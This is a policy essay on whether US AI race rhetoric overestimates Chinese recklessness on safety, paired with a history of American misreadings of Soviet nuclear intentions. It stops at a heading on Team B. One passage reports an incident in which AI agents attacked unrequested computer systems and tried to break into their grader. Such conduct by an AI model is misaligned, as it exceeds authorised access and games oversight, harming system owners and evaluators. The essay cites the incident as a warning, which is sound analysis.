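# Do AI race narratives overestimate rivals' willingness to cut safety corners?

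## The claim that rivals will skip AI safeguards, and four things "reckless" can mean

The AI race narrative presents artificial intelligence as a contest between states, chiefly the United States and China, in which falling behind is the main danger. American officials and the heads of AI companies often argue from this that if the United States slows or regulates its own companies, China will carry on without the same precautions and pull ahead. The world, they say, will then get the dangerous technology anyway, from a worse actor. This argument rests partly on the judgment that China is more willing than the United States to cut safety corners, meaning to build, release or field an AI system without the tests, safeguards or delays that its known risks call for.

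During the Cold War, American government analysts spent decades trying to work out how ready the Soviet Union was to fight a nuclear war. Later evidence from the Soviet side showed that they had got much of it wrong, sometimes by thinking too well of Moscow. Washington may now be repeating the worst of those errors with China. This is hard to check because people who call a rival reckless can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

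### What officials and executives have said

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling on companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that they shared his concerns. When reporters asked President Trump about it the next day, he said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI, wins" (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN the same day that there should be no moratorium because "China will overlap us", and that if Congress rushed into regulation, "we will lose the race to China". Within days Trump was calling the slowdown campaign a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy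 that helps China*, 2026).

In the Associated Press account, published by ABC News as *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), Trump accepted that some regulation was necessary, without giving specifics, and Johnson wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures". Both argued that China would not wait, but in these reports neither called Chinese developers careless.

The fuller version of the claim comes from Amodei. In January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going". He gave two reasons: the technology has enormous economic and military value, and nobody has a way to enforce a halt. "I don't see how we could possibly convince them to stop", he added. His September essay makes a harsher claim about safety, that projects associated with the Chinese Communist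 Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". The education writer Stefan Bauschard quotes and disputes that line in *The Race to What?* (2026), though he otherwise agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. Alignment risks are the dangers of a system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. The gravest is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop or correct.

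According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Americans worried in 2021 and 2022 about the misuse of advanced AI in general, then came to see China as the actor most likely to misuse it. The United States followed with sweeping export controls on advanced chips in October 2022. By February 2025, opponents of safety bills in the United States routinely objected that China would jump ahead. Amodei called that objection "absolutely correct" in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk.

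### Safeguards, open weights and the gap between the countries

AI developers use several kinds of safeguards. Before releasing a model, they test whether it can help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and whether it deceives its testers. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter and monitor what customers ask of it, and protect the model's files from theft. They can also withhold a model or limit who can use it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to its Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself. Many developers also publish a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, so that outsiders can judge the work.

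Several of these layers work only if the developer keeps control of the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so a user with some skill can remove the refusals and use the model without a company monitoring it. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a May policy paper on competition with China, lists the frequent release of capable open-weight models among its complaints about Chinese companies, but notes that those companies now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. Open release does not in itself show indifference to safety, since people have other reasons for it, such as wanting to keep a powerful technology out of the hands of a few firms. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei played down the importance of open release. He said that security depended on how powerful a model was, and that he would not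 want a very powerful one to reach China by theft or by publication.

A frontier model is one of the most capable yet built. In early 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Americans with its R1 model, Amodei counted three to five companies in the United States that could build a frontier or near-frontier model, and one in China. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" but called such estimates uncertain. The gap in computing power is far wider. According to one analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% as much in 2027.

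Anthropic attributes the small gap between the models partly to talent and partly to evasion. It says Chinese companies get American chips through smugglers, rent them in foreign data centres, and practise distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, and lobbying plays its own part in the race story. But its explanation matters for the claim about restraint, because a follower that copies depends on the leader.

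### Four premises

The claim is that China can reach the frontier, that it cares less about safety than the United States does, that it will not reciprocate U.S. restraint, and that U.S. restraint therefore gains nothing.

There is as much doubt about whether China is aiming for the AI frontier as about whether it can get there. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China that the two countries appear to be running different races. He said American companies chase the most capable system at any cost, hoping for an AI that can replace much of the workforce and improve itself, while Chinese companies seek wide adoption with free models that are cheap to develop and good enough for many purposes. If he is right, an American pause would not automatically give China the frontier, because somebody there would have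 to decide to pay for it. Anthropic thinks somebody would. It describes the Party as highly motivated to lead and points to tens of billions of dollars in state money. But China's dependence on copying is another reason to doubt that it would take the lead during a pause. Anthropic reckons that closing off export-control evasion and distillation might extend the American lead to between 12 and 24 months, which implies that China stays close largely through access to American chips and models. If the American frontier slowed, China would have less to copy, though nobody has measured how much less.

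The premise that China cares less about safety matters less to the argument than one would expect. Anthropic supports it by pointing to how few safety tests Chinese companies publish and how readily their models comply with dangerous requests. Even if all of that is correct, it would not explain why China would keep going, because a careful but distrustful rival would keep going too. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek who expects AI to match his own specialist work within a year and mourns it. He goes on building it because, if he slacked off, "other companies' models would develop all the same". He also distrusts Anthropic and OpenAI with the most advanced systems. Amodei reasons the same way, and nobody would take that as proof that he is careless. A low regard for safety does matter elsewhere in the argument, because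 it would make a Chinese lead more dangerous and an agreement less likely to hold.

In 2025 Amodei defended the premise that Beijing will not reciprocate. He told ChinaTalk that one law can bind all the American companies, whereas the two states live in "Hobbesian international anarchy", with no authority over them. He understood that American delegations sent to talk about AI safety had met little interest. He said treaties might make things perhaps 10% safer, which would be worth having, but only truly compelling evidence of danger could achieve more. Part of this is now out of date. During the Beijing summit in May, Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models. By November the White House had agreed with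 China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei (2026) applauded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Neither step is a slowdown, and a government can want to keep terrorists away from AI while racing to build it. The premise is about what China would do if the United States held back, which the United States has not done in any way that would test it.

It also assumes a one-sided pause, while most people who want a pause want a mutual one, as Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out. The campaign group Pause AI, for example, asks for an enforced treaty that China signs too. "They would keep going" is a strong reply to a one-sided pause, but using it against a treaty means predicting that China would refuse to sign or would cheat, and that prediction needs a separate argument.

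Even if the argument's premises were all true, it would not follow that restraint at home gains nothing, because an American company's care reduces the danger from its own systems whatever China does. The main example in Amodei's September essay is what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them. He judges that a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could do catastrophic damage, and adds that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. More caution inside an American laboratory would have helped there, without any restraint from China. Caution may also slow the United States only modestly. Astral Codex Ten starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the rules safety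 advocates actually propose would set the United States back 1 or 2% in the race. This is one writer's rough estimate and it leaves out a full halt, but it suggests that Johnson's "we will lose the race" is exaggerated. A narrower version of the premise still holds. American restraint does not by itself make a Chinese system safer, and enough of it would lose the United States its lead.

### Against slowing down, or for getting ahead first

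People use the claim in two ways, which lead to different laws. Johnson uses it to argue against a moratorium and against hurried regulation of any kind. Amodei and Anthropic use it to argue that the United States needs a lead large enough to give it time to be careful.

The second idea predates the present dispute. In 2024, *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, warned that rivals in a tight race would abandon caution for fear of each other, so every month of lead would matter for safety. The following year, Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States is two years ahead, it can spend six months of that on making its own systems safe and still be in front. On this view, export controls on chips are attractive because they lengthen the lead without anyone in America having to hurry. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls the lead a buffer that democracies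 can "spend" on building more carefully.

Anthropic argued in a May 2026 paper that when Chinese laboratories are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pushed to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to make rules for fear of losing ground. A commanding American lead, it said, relieves that pressure and gives Washington the leverage to get Beijing to cooperate on safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar point at the May summit, saying that China was interested in discussing guardrails only because the United States was ahead.

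In September, Amodei set out a three-step plan for pacing: embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with the access of an employee; coordination among companies in democracies on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress; and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments, with due attention to verification. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for anyone else. In the November essay, he still calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he asks for legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the essay's reply to the objection about China: there are other ways to hold China back, and the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

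How much slowing can a lead pay for? Bauschard reports the limit in Amodei's September essay: the democracies can slow by the length of their lead and no more. Write *L* for the lead in months, *S* for the months of progress that the United States gives up, and *R* for the months that China loses or gives up in consequence. The lead that remains is

*L* − *S* + *R*.

Amodei's example from 2025 has *L* = 24, *S* = 6 and *R* = 0, which leaves a lead of 18 months. The September essay is more ambitious, holding that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If we take the shorter figure, 12 months, and read "several months" of lead as six, then with *R* = 0 the United States ends up six months behind. To get the time he wants and stay level, either the lead must first grow to a year, which is the purpose of the chip controls, or *R* must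 be six months. A company that wanted to slow down alone would have even less time, because its American competitors would not stop either. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous critic CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use when it matters.

The simplest version of the race claim sets *R* at zero. *R* rises if Beijing responds to restraint by holding back too. It also rises, even without goodwill, if Chinese companies have less to copy. It could fall below zero if Beijing saw an opening and sped up. Much of the dispute over Chinese attitudes to safety is about the value of *R*.

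### Four kinds of recklessness

Aggressive intent is the readiness to start a war or to use a technology to attack or coerce others. A government can have it without cutting safety corners. For example, it could build a powerful hacking model, bring in outside testers, spend a year fixing what they find, guard the model closely, and then use it to black out a neighbour's power grid.

Treaty-breaking is secretly doing what one has agreed not to do. For example, a country might sign a limit on the size of AI training runs, then exceed it in an undeclared data centre because its leaders are sure that the other signatories are cheating. It might still run every known test on the resulting model and have no hostile intentions toward anyone.

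Accident tolerance means accepting a high chance of unintended disaster for the sake of speed, cost or output. Suppose a railway ministry's engineers report, after thorough trials, that a new AI controller has a one in twenty chance of causing a mass-casualty crash in its first year. The minister reads the report and switches the controller on anyway because freight is running late. The minister has shown accident tolerance, even though the ministry tested the controller very well, broke no promise and threatened no foreign state.

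Thin safety practice means that a developer does little testing or safeguarding, whether because it is unwilling, lacks the means or faces no pressure to do more. For example, a state laboratory with three evaluators and no biologist might release a model after a week of checks. The director would have held it back if she had known that it could help someone make a pathogen, but nobody on her staff knew how to find out. She needs staff, money and perhaps a rule requiring her to hire them, none of which would change the decision of the railway minister, who understood the risk and accepted it.

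Governments can be reckless in more than one of these senses, but a writer who switches between them without saying so confuses the argument. Amodei's sentence about Chinese projects running alignment risks concerns accident tolerance or thin practice, and he does not say which. In the same sentence, he predicts that those projects could come to dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones, which is a fear about aggressive intent. His January remark about the lack of enforcement partly expresses a fear of treaty-breaking. Anthropic's paper describes at length how the Party uses AI for censorship and for surveillance in Xinjiang, and gives one paragraph to what Chinese laboratories do about safety.

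An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, objects to one of these slides. It argues that the threat a country poses to others depends on whether it is "aggressive", while "autocratic" describes only how it treats its own people. The distinction is sound, but it does not defeat Anthropic's case, because the paper also cites Chinese hacking of foreign companies and governments, which is conduct toward others. Still, neither the repression nor the hacking can establish that China tolerates accidents, and a party that prizes control has some reason to fear a machine that escapes it. Reassuring evidence calls for the same caution, since a Chinese scientist's sincere worry about loss of control is very weak evidence of what the armed forces would do with a system that worked.

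### Overestimated compared with what?

Whether Americans overestimate a rival's recklessness depends on what their belief is compared with. Comparing it with what the rival turns out to do can give a different answer from comparing it with what the Americans do themselves.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Washington believes Chinese companies release eight in ten of their strongest models without serious testing. If the true figure is four in ten, Washington has overestimated how often they skip testing. If the true figure is eight in ten but American companies skip testing on seven in ten of theirs, Washington is right about China but wrong in the belief that drives the race claim, which is that handing the lead to China means handing it to someone much less careful. The September essay makes this kind of comparison when it describes Chinese projects as running risks that American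 companies are "carefully preventing". Amodei's own account of the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, and of milder ones elsewhere in the industry, weakens the American half of the comparison.

For the Soviet Union both comparisons are possible, because archives opened and retired officers talked. For China and AI the first is mostly impossible, because no archives have opened and the central prediction is about a response to American restraint that has not taken place. The remaining evidence is present conduct, such as what Chinese companies test and publish, what officials sign, and what the armed forces buy. A person can also prepare for the worst without believing it likely. An official who says that the country cannot take the chance has not estimated how likely the worst is, so he cannot have overestimated or underestimated it. He makes an error only when he starts to treat the precaution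 as a description of the rival.

### Spirals, deterrence and mirror-imaging

The best-known framework for such errors is in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), by the American political scientist Robert Jervis. He described two explanations of why hostility between states grows. In the spiral model, neither side wants a fight, but each arms out of fear, mistakes the other's defensive steps for aggression, and arms further. Threats then make matters worse. People who hold this view tend to cite 1914. In the deterrence model, one side really is an aggressor and takes restraint for weakness, so concessions encourage it to press on until someone stops it. The usual example is Hitler in the 1930s.

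The two models recommend opposite policies, and which one fits depends largely on what the rival wants, which is usually in dispute. The rival's conduct alone often can't settle the question, because a frightened state and an aggressive one may both respond to pressure by building more weapons.

American arguments about AI divide along the same line, sometimes over a single fact. Bessent and Anthropic expect a large American lead to bring Beijing to negotiate, which is deterrence reasoning. Bauschard, citing a 2025 report by the research group FP Analytics, describes a spiral. He fears that Chinese leaders would see the lead as a closing window and might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A small episode from September 2026 also fits the spiral model. Amodei proposed that the United States slow down, and Hsiao reports that Chinese state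 media described the idea as an American strategy of containment. That description had some basis, since his plan keeps the export controls in place. The same week, the American president called the proposal a gift to China.

Mirror-imaging, as intelligence analysts call it, is a more ordinary mistake. It means filling gaps in one's knowledge of a rival by assuming that he reasons as one would oneself, and it can make him seem either more or less careful than he is. An American safety researcher may suppose that Chinese officials must share her fears because the evidence seems so clear to her. An American executive who thinks he would exploit a competitor's pause may suppose that Beijing would too. People just as commonly make the opposite mistake of explaining their own side's conduct by its circumstances and the rival's by its character. They may think that an American company releases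 a model early because of competition, but that a Chinese company does so because it does not care about safety. Anthropic's paper avoids this second mistake in at least one place, where it predicts that a close race would put the same pressure on companies in both countries.

Jervis was writing about fear and ambition, and his models fit aggressive intent best. They are less useful for the laboratory with three evaluators. Its staff will not learn to test for pathogens from threats or concessions, but they might from a published testing method. Amodei allowed for this in the same 2025 interview in which he endorsed the argument that China would jump ahead. Anthropic publishes much of its work on making models reliable, and he said he would be happy to see DeepSeek copy it.

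## Soviet nuclear doctrine: what American analysts believed and what Soviet officials later said

In the 1970s, American specialists on the Soviet Union disagreed about whether its leaders were willing to start a nuclear war and expected to win it. Outsiders can now partly check who was right, because around 1990 Soviet officers and officials began telling Americans what they had planned and feared.

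By the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other in response to an attack. American strategists called this mutual assured destruction, and many of them thought it made nuclear war pointless for both countries. American specialists disagreed about whether Moscow relied on deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by making sure the attacker would suffer terribly for it, or planned to win a nuclear war.

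### The case that Moscow expected to win

Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, published "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War" in the magazine *Commentary* in July 1977. He argued that Soviet strategists wanted victory rather than deterrence, superior forces rather than sufficient ones, and the advantage of striking first. He wrote that they did not see nuclear war as mutual suicide, because they believed the better-prepared country "could win and emerge a viable society". *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) quotes those words from a book that Pipes published in 1981. *U.S. Defense* (Gadecki, 1977), an article in Harvard's student newspaper, reports a talk he gave there in October 1977. He said that most of the Carter administration wrongly accepted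 the theory of mutual destruction. He expected the Soviets to be ahead in almost every aspect of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982.

Pipes relied heavily on what Soviet officers wrote for one another. The standard work, *Military Strategy* (1962), edited by Marshal Vasilii Sokolovskii, treated nuclear weapons as the decisive means of fighting a world war. Other American readers of this literature, such as Joseph Douglass and Amoretta Hoeber, found that it described specific conditions that would count as victory.

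Supporters also drew on Russian history. According to Reason's *Soviet Realism* (1981), it had taught Soviet leaders that a nation could lose vast numbers of people and much territory and still win. The members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had also served under Stalin, when the state killed millions of its own citizens. The Harvard International Review's *Implications of Soviet Strategy* further argues that, even if nobody wants a war, when both sides know who would win a nuclear exchange, the stronger can escalate any lesser quarrel and expect the weaker to back down.

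According to Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*, Brezhnev, the Soviet leader from 1964 to 1982, publicly called nuclear war "unwinnable" and "madness", and five months before his death he promised the United Nations that his country would not use nuclear weapons first. Pipes and those who agreed with him gave more weight to what the generals told one another. That is sensible when a government has reason to deceive, but generals everywhere write about how to win. Showing that Soviet leaders were willing to start a war requires some evidence about the leaders themselves, not only military manuals.

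### What other Americans thought

John Hines, a former US Army officer who worked on Soviet strategy inside the American government in the 1980s, categorized the American views of the time in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995). He found that nearly all the experts believed Moscow did not want a nuclear war but would try to win if one came. Fritz Ermarth held a version of this view in 1978. His article *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought*, now in the CIA's files, describes a Soviet effort to survive as a nation and defeat the main enemy in some meaningful way if deterrence failed. The effort was also meant to help deter war. Raymond Garthoff, a scholar who had taken part in arms control talks, had an even more favorable view of Moscow. He believed its leaders had stopped seeking superiority and regarded mutual deterrence as basically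 stable.

U.S. government analysts were split. The National Intelligence Estimate of December 1976, the intelligence agencies' agreed written judgment, stated that under Soviet doctrine a nuclear war could be won. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the intelligence branches of the armed services went further, saying that Soviet leaders thought they could build the forces to wage such a war and dominate the world afterwards. The State Department's intelligence bureau refused to describe Soviet aims as "war-winning."

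Senior officials told Hines that they had been sceptical of the darker view. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said he had concluded that Soviet civilian leaders did not think they could win and that their generals did not really expect the country to survive. James Schlesinger, defence secretary from 1973 to 1975, had been unsure whether the Soviets believed their own "pep talk". These officials spoke in late 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing, so they may have remembered being more sceptical than they were. But the written record also shows that only a minority held the strongest hawkish view, that Moscow was prepared to start a nuclear war and expected to win it. Hines describes this minority as a small, vocal group that had real influence from about 1975 to 1985. Pipes, a prominent member, headed Team B, a panel of outsiders that challenged the official estimates in 1976.

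### Asking the other side

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment compares American military strength with that of rivals. Its director, Andrew Marshall, commissioned the contractor BDM Federal to try to settle such questions in a two-volume study, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995). The second volume contains records of interviews with 22 people from the Soviet side and seven Americans. One Soviet interviewee, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, had run the General Staff, which planned Soviet military operations, in the later 1980s. Another, General Andrian Danilevich, had led the writing of the General Staff's three-volume work on strategy. Others had designed missiles, tested weapons, modelled wars on computers or overseen the arms industry for the party. Hines drew on the same interviews for his thesis.

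The interviewers asked everyone the same questions where possible, tried to see people alone so that colleagues could not intimidate them or coordinate stories with them, and interviewed the best-informed several times over three or four years. They then compared the answers with published American analyses, summaries of the 1976 and 1983 National Intelligence Estimates, Team B's report, and what the American officials remembered believing.

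The method has weaknesses, several of which Hines and colleagues admit. Many of the Russians disliked tape recorders, so some of the records rest on notes or the interviewer's memory. These men had just lost the Cold War and had good reason to present themselves as prudent, misunderstood defenders. They also contradicted one another. For example, Akhromeev denied that the General Staff had thought war imminent in 1983, while General Gelii Batenin, who had worked for him, remembered no tenser period since the Cuban missile crisis. Hines could not check who was right because he had no access to Soviet archives for the years after 1963.

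He also had a stake in the debate. In the early 1980s he had argued inside the government that Soviet commanders wanted to avoid nuclear use, a position his thesis largely vindicates. He describes with some bitterness how intelligence managers cut his briefing for the Joint Chiefs of Staff from hours to twelve minutes.

Still, lecture notes from the Soviet General Staff academy largely agree with what the retired generals said in interviews. An Afghan colonel who attended the academy between 1973 and 1975 copied out the lectures, often word for word, and gave them to the Americans in 1981. The lecturers were there to train officers and had no foreign audience to reassure. The interviewees also admitted things that reflected badly on them, which makes the rest of what they said somewhat easier to believe.

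### Men who were afraid of the war they were planning

In 1972, according to Danilevich, the General Staff showed Brezhnev, Prime Minister Kosygin and Defence Minister Grechko the results of a simulated American first strike that killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 percent of the country's industry. The officers then gave Brezhnev a real button and asked him to press it to order retaliation. He was pale and sweating, his hand shook, and he asked Grechko several times whether this was definitely an exercise. Danilevich said that the political leaders had not taken part in another nuclear exercise by the time he left the General Staff in 1990. This is one man's recollection from twenty years later, though he was present at the exercise.

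In June 1968, Iurii Mozzhorin, the head of the missile industry's main research institute, presented calculations at a Defence Ministry meeting attended by Grechko. They showed that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. In the early 1970s, Soviet analysts modelled the use of nuclear weapons on a European front and found that firing only 2 percent of the available weapons would halt all operations for two days. By 1981 the General Staff had decided that nuclear weapons would be catastrophic in Europe and of no help to the troops.

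Few people saw such results, because officials never circulated the 1972 findings and later modellers made nuclear war look more bearable by assuming, for instance, that some warheads would miss or fail to explode. Vitalii Tsygichko, who modelled European wars for military intelligence, said that ideology required an official belief in victory. Pipes had therefore identified a real Soviet doctrine, one that officers had to profess in print whatever their own calculations showed.

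Burr and Savranskaya overstate the case when they write that no one in the leadership believed the country could survive a nuclear war. Danilevich conceded that survival was still considered possible until the early 1980s. The state also spent enormous sums on shelters and food stocks, and Tsygichko took this to mean that the leaders were prepared to enter a nuclear war in some circumstances. Hines sees the shelters mainly as preparation for being attacked. The shelters are consistent with both interpretations, but neither they nor the interviews reveal a plan to start a war.

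Almost everyone whom Hines interviewed on the Soviet side said that they had expected the United States to strike first. Their reasoning is a good example of mirror-imaging. In the mid-1960s, Soviet engineers set off charges in the ground near missile silos to imitate nuclear explosions. They counted a missile as lost if it could not be launched within hours, even if the only problem was a jammed silo door. By that measure, silos were very fragile, and explosions at ground level were far more effective against them than explosions in the air. American planners used a stricter measure because they wanted damage that a satellite could see. When Soviet analysts studied photographs of American silos, which had thin covers and were close together, they assumed that the Americans also knew how fragile such silos were. They concluded that the United States must intend to fire those missiles first.

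The Soviet fear of an American first strike was exaggerated but had some basis. Burr and Savranskaya show from declassified histories that American war plans in the early 1960s included an option to strike first on unmistakable warning of a Soviet attack.

### Why the missiles misled the people who counted them

American analysts had to infer Brezhnev's intentions from the Soviet Union's large missile arsenal. They saw the country deploy up to a dozen types of intercontinental missile at once, build more missiles than it had silos for, harden its command posts and shorten its launch times. Many concluded that Moscow was carrying out a deliberate plan to fight and win a nuclear war.

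The interviews pointed instead to the arms industry. The Military-Industrial Commission and the party department that supervised weapons factories largely decided what the armed forces received. Vitalii Kataev, who worked in that department, recalled a factory director who asked Dmitrii Ustinov, the defence minister from 1976, to take a few dozen extra missiles. Ustinov asked what he would do with them. "But if you don't, how will we feed the workers?" the director replied, and Ustinov took them. When a senior missile specialist proposed reducing the many missile types to two or three, Ustinov refused because he feared unemployment. In July 1969 Soviet leaders met near Yalta to choose between two new missiles from rival design bureaus, but ended up building both.

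American analysts wrongly inferred that the Soviet Union's surplus missiles were a reserve for reloading silos in a long nuclear war, and the 1983 National Intelligence Estimate projected the reserve's size and purpose. A specialist at the Soviet rocket forces' institute later wrote that by 1979 there were ten times as many missiles in storage as the forces on alert required, because factories kept delivering missiles that the ministry had not ordered.

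An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leadership planning a long nuclear war has a 90 percent chance of stockpiling spare missiles and any other leadership has a 10 percent chance. Finding spares then multiplies the odds of a war plan by nine. But if factories that nobody can restrain would produce the same stockpile 90 percent of the time without such a plan, finding spares does not change the odds. Hines accepts that Americans could not reasonably have known how powerful the industrialists were. They could still have recognized that they did not know, and he complains that analysts on both sides of the argument attacked anyone who called the evidence ambiguous.

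Some of the errors were less excusable. Hines watched analysts in the 1980s cite quotations from the 1950s and 1960s as proof of current Soviet intentions, as if doctrine had not changed along with the weapons, leaders and calculations. Some translated *voina*, the ordinary Russian word for war, as "war-fighting", and colleagues who knew no Russian took that for a Soviet concept. Hines also suspected that Americans who wanted their own country to prepare for fighting a nuclear war found it safer to describe a Soviet Union that was already doing so. One senior strategist admitted to him that frustration with American policy had influenced his enthusiasm for this view of the Soviets.

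In a covering memorandum to the study he had sponsored, Marshall noted that Hines had left BDM before finishing it and that he himself was not entirely satisfied with the findings. Burr and Savranskaya take his doubt to be about the role of industry, and there are grounds for it. Several witnesses were officers who had fought the industrialists for years and enjoyed blaming them, though Kataev had worked on the industrial side. There were also military arguments for the build-up. Sergei Blagovolin, an economist, told Hines and colleagues about a Soviet estimate from around 1971 that American factories could produce 50 nuclear submarines and 50,000 tanks a year within months of mobilising. Officials used it to justify Soviet arms programmes through the next two decades. Fear and factory politics therefore both encouraged the build-up, and the interviews are not enough to determine how much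 each contributed.

Former officials also admitted that Moscow had built up its arsenal to try to gain nuclear superiority, and according to Tsygichko it accepted parity as official policy only after 1985. The hawks, rather than Garthoff, were right about this. But Soviet leaders wanted superiority for a different reason from the one Pipes gave. They believed they had to be ahead to be safe, because a balance could not last when new technology might upset it at any time. By their own estimate, better accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American arsenal by the early 1980s.

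Hines concludes that if the United States had cut back its programmes, the Soviet Union would probably have continued with its own. An American who predicted this would therefore probably have been right about Soviet conduct, even if he was wrong to think that Moscow wanted a war.

### Striking first and striking just before

The Americans may have worried too little about one danger, Soviet pre-emption. Unlike an unprovoked first strike, pre-emption is an attack on an enemy believed to be about to strike. The Soviet witnesses denied that their country had ever meant to start a nuclear war, but they did not deny having planned to pre-empt.

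In the 1960s Soviet planners had little choice but to plan on striking first. Their missiles took five or six hours to fuel and another two or three to fit with warheads, so American missiles would have arrived long before they were ready. The older commanders also remembered June 1941, when Hitler's attack caught the army unprepared. Grechko, the defence minister from 1967 to 1976, said that he did not want to wait to be struck on the head again. He cancelled a mobile missile that would have been harder to destroy and blocked the strengthening of silos. An aide to Ustinov concluded that Grechko favoured a first strike, which official policy forbade. Pipes's 1977 description of a Soviet military that believed in striking first was close to the views of Grechko, who had run it until the year before.

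Grechko formally lost the argument at the Yalta meeting in 1969, when the leadership adopted the principle that the country should be able to absorb or answer an attack, instead of having to forestall it. He slipped out of the back door of his country house to avoid the official collecting signatures, and after he eventually signed, he delayed the work for years. By the mid-1970s the Soviets had missiles they could launch in about a minute, so they could fire while American warheads were still in the air. The academy lecturers of 1973 to 1975 taught this method for intercontinental war and left pre-emption open only for battles and campaigns within a region such as Europe.

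Danilevich said Moscow gave up pre-emption altogether by 1980. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said the General Staff never accepted waiting to be hit, because it doubted its communications would survive an attack. One specialist had calculated that after a full American attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2 percent of its missiles, and the rocket forces' institute put the figure at 10 percent. The same worry led engineers to design Dead Hand, a system for launching the missiles automatically. Akhromeev told Hines that pre-emption was never practical because the politicians would have taken too long to decide.

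Hines judges that the Soviet military would not have ruled out pre-emption in a crisis, especially one without firm political leadership. American officials were divided, but several thought Soviet pre-emption improbable except as part of a war in Europe, and Schlesinger considered it a remote possibility. Burr and Savranskaya point out the danger in this view. A president who believed that Moscow would not pre-empt might have put American forces on alert as a warning, and Soviet officers might have mistaken the alert for the beginning of an attack. The president would have been right that Moscow did not want war, but acting on that belief could still have helped to cause one.

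### The plans for Europe

When East Germany collapsed, its military archives passed to the West German government. The German Defence Ministry studied them and reported that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had regularly used nuclear weapons in its exercises in the late 1970s and early 1980s, sometimes in a surprise first strike, to break through NATO's defences. This seemed at first to prove the hawks right. The historian Beatrice Heuser studied the same records and found that in these exercises NATO was always the first to prepare a nuclear launch, and the Pact then tried to strike before NATO could fire. General Makhmut Gareev, who had been responsible for Soviet exercises, insisted that his orders forbade practising any other scenario. His word alone would be weak evidence, but Heuser's reading of the files supports it.

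Soviet plans for a ground war looked less defensive. Under Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977 to 1984, Soviet planners worked out how to overrun Western Europe with conventional forces, fast enough that NATO would have no good moment to use its nuclear weapons. Glantz (2014), in *Reagan and the Soviet Union*, describes tank groups that would drive deep behind the front and mix with NATO troops, so that NATO could not fire without hitting its own side. Batenin said that the first operation was to cover 500 kilometres in five to seven days, with half the tanks expected to be lost. The plan was officially a counter-offensive after a NATO attack, but it would have worked equally well without one. Batenin also hinted that the new SS-20 missile, which threatened all of Western Europe, had increased some officers' appetite for war.

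Ogarkov wanted to keep such a war from going nuclear, but Glantz thinks his plan risked setting off a general nuclear war by accident. In its exercises, NATO assumed that it would have to turn to nuclear weapons within days of a Soviet breakthrough. Its supreme commander in the early 1980s told Hines that he might have had to ask for permission to use them after as few as three days. So the better the Soviet offensive went, the sooner NATO would have begun the nuclear preparations that Soviet officers were watching for. They listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear command network and expected to notice when crews fitted warheads to missiles. Batenin told Hines and colleagues that once Soviet officers noticed this, they would have wanted to launch their own nuclear strike first. When Hines asked whether they would have held back if NATO was clearly preparing to fire only ten weapons,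 Batenin said he doubted it.

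## Team B: the outside review of 1976

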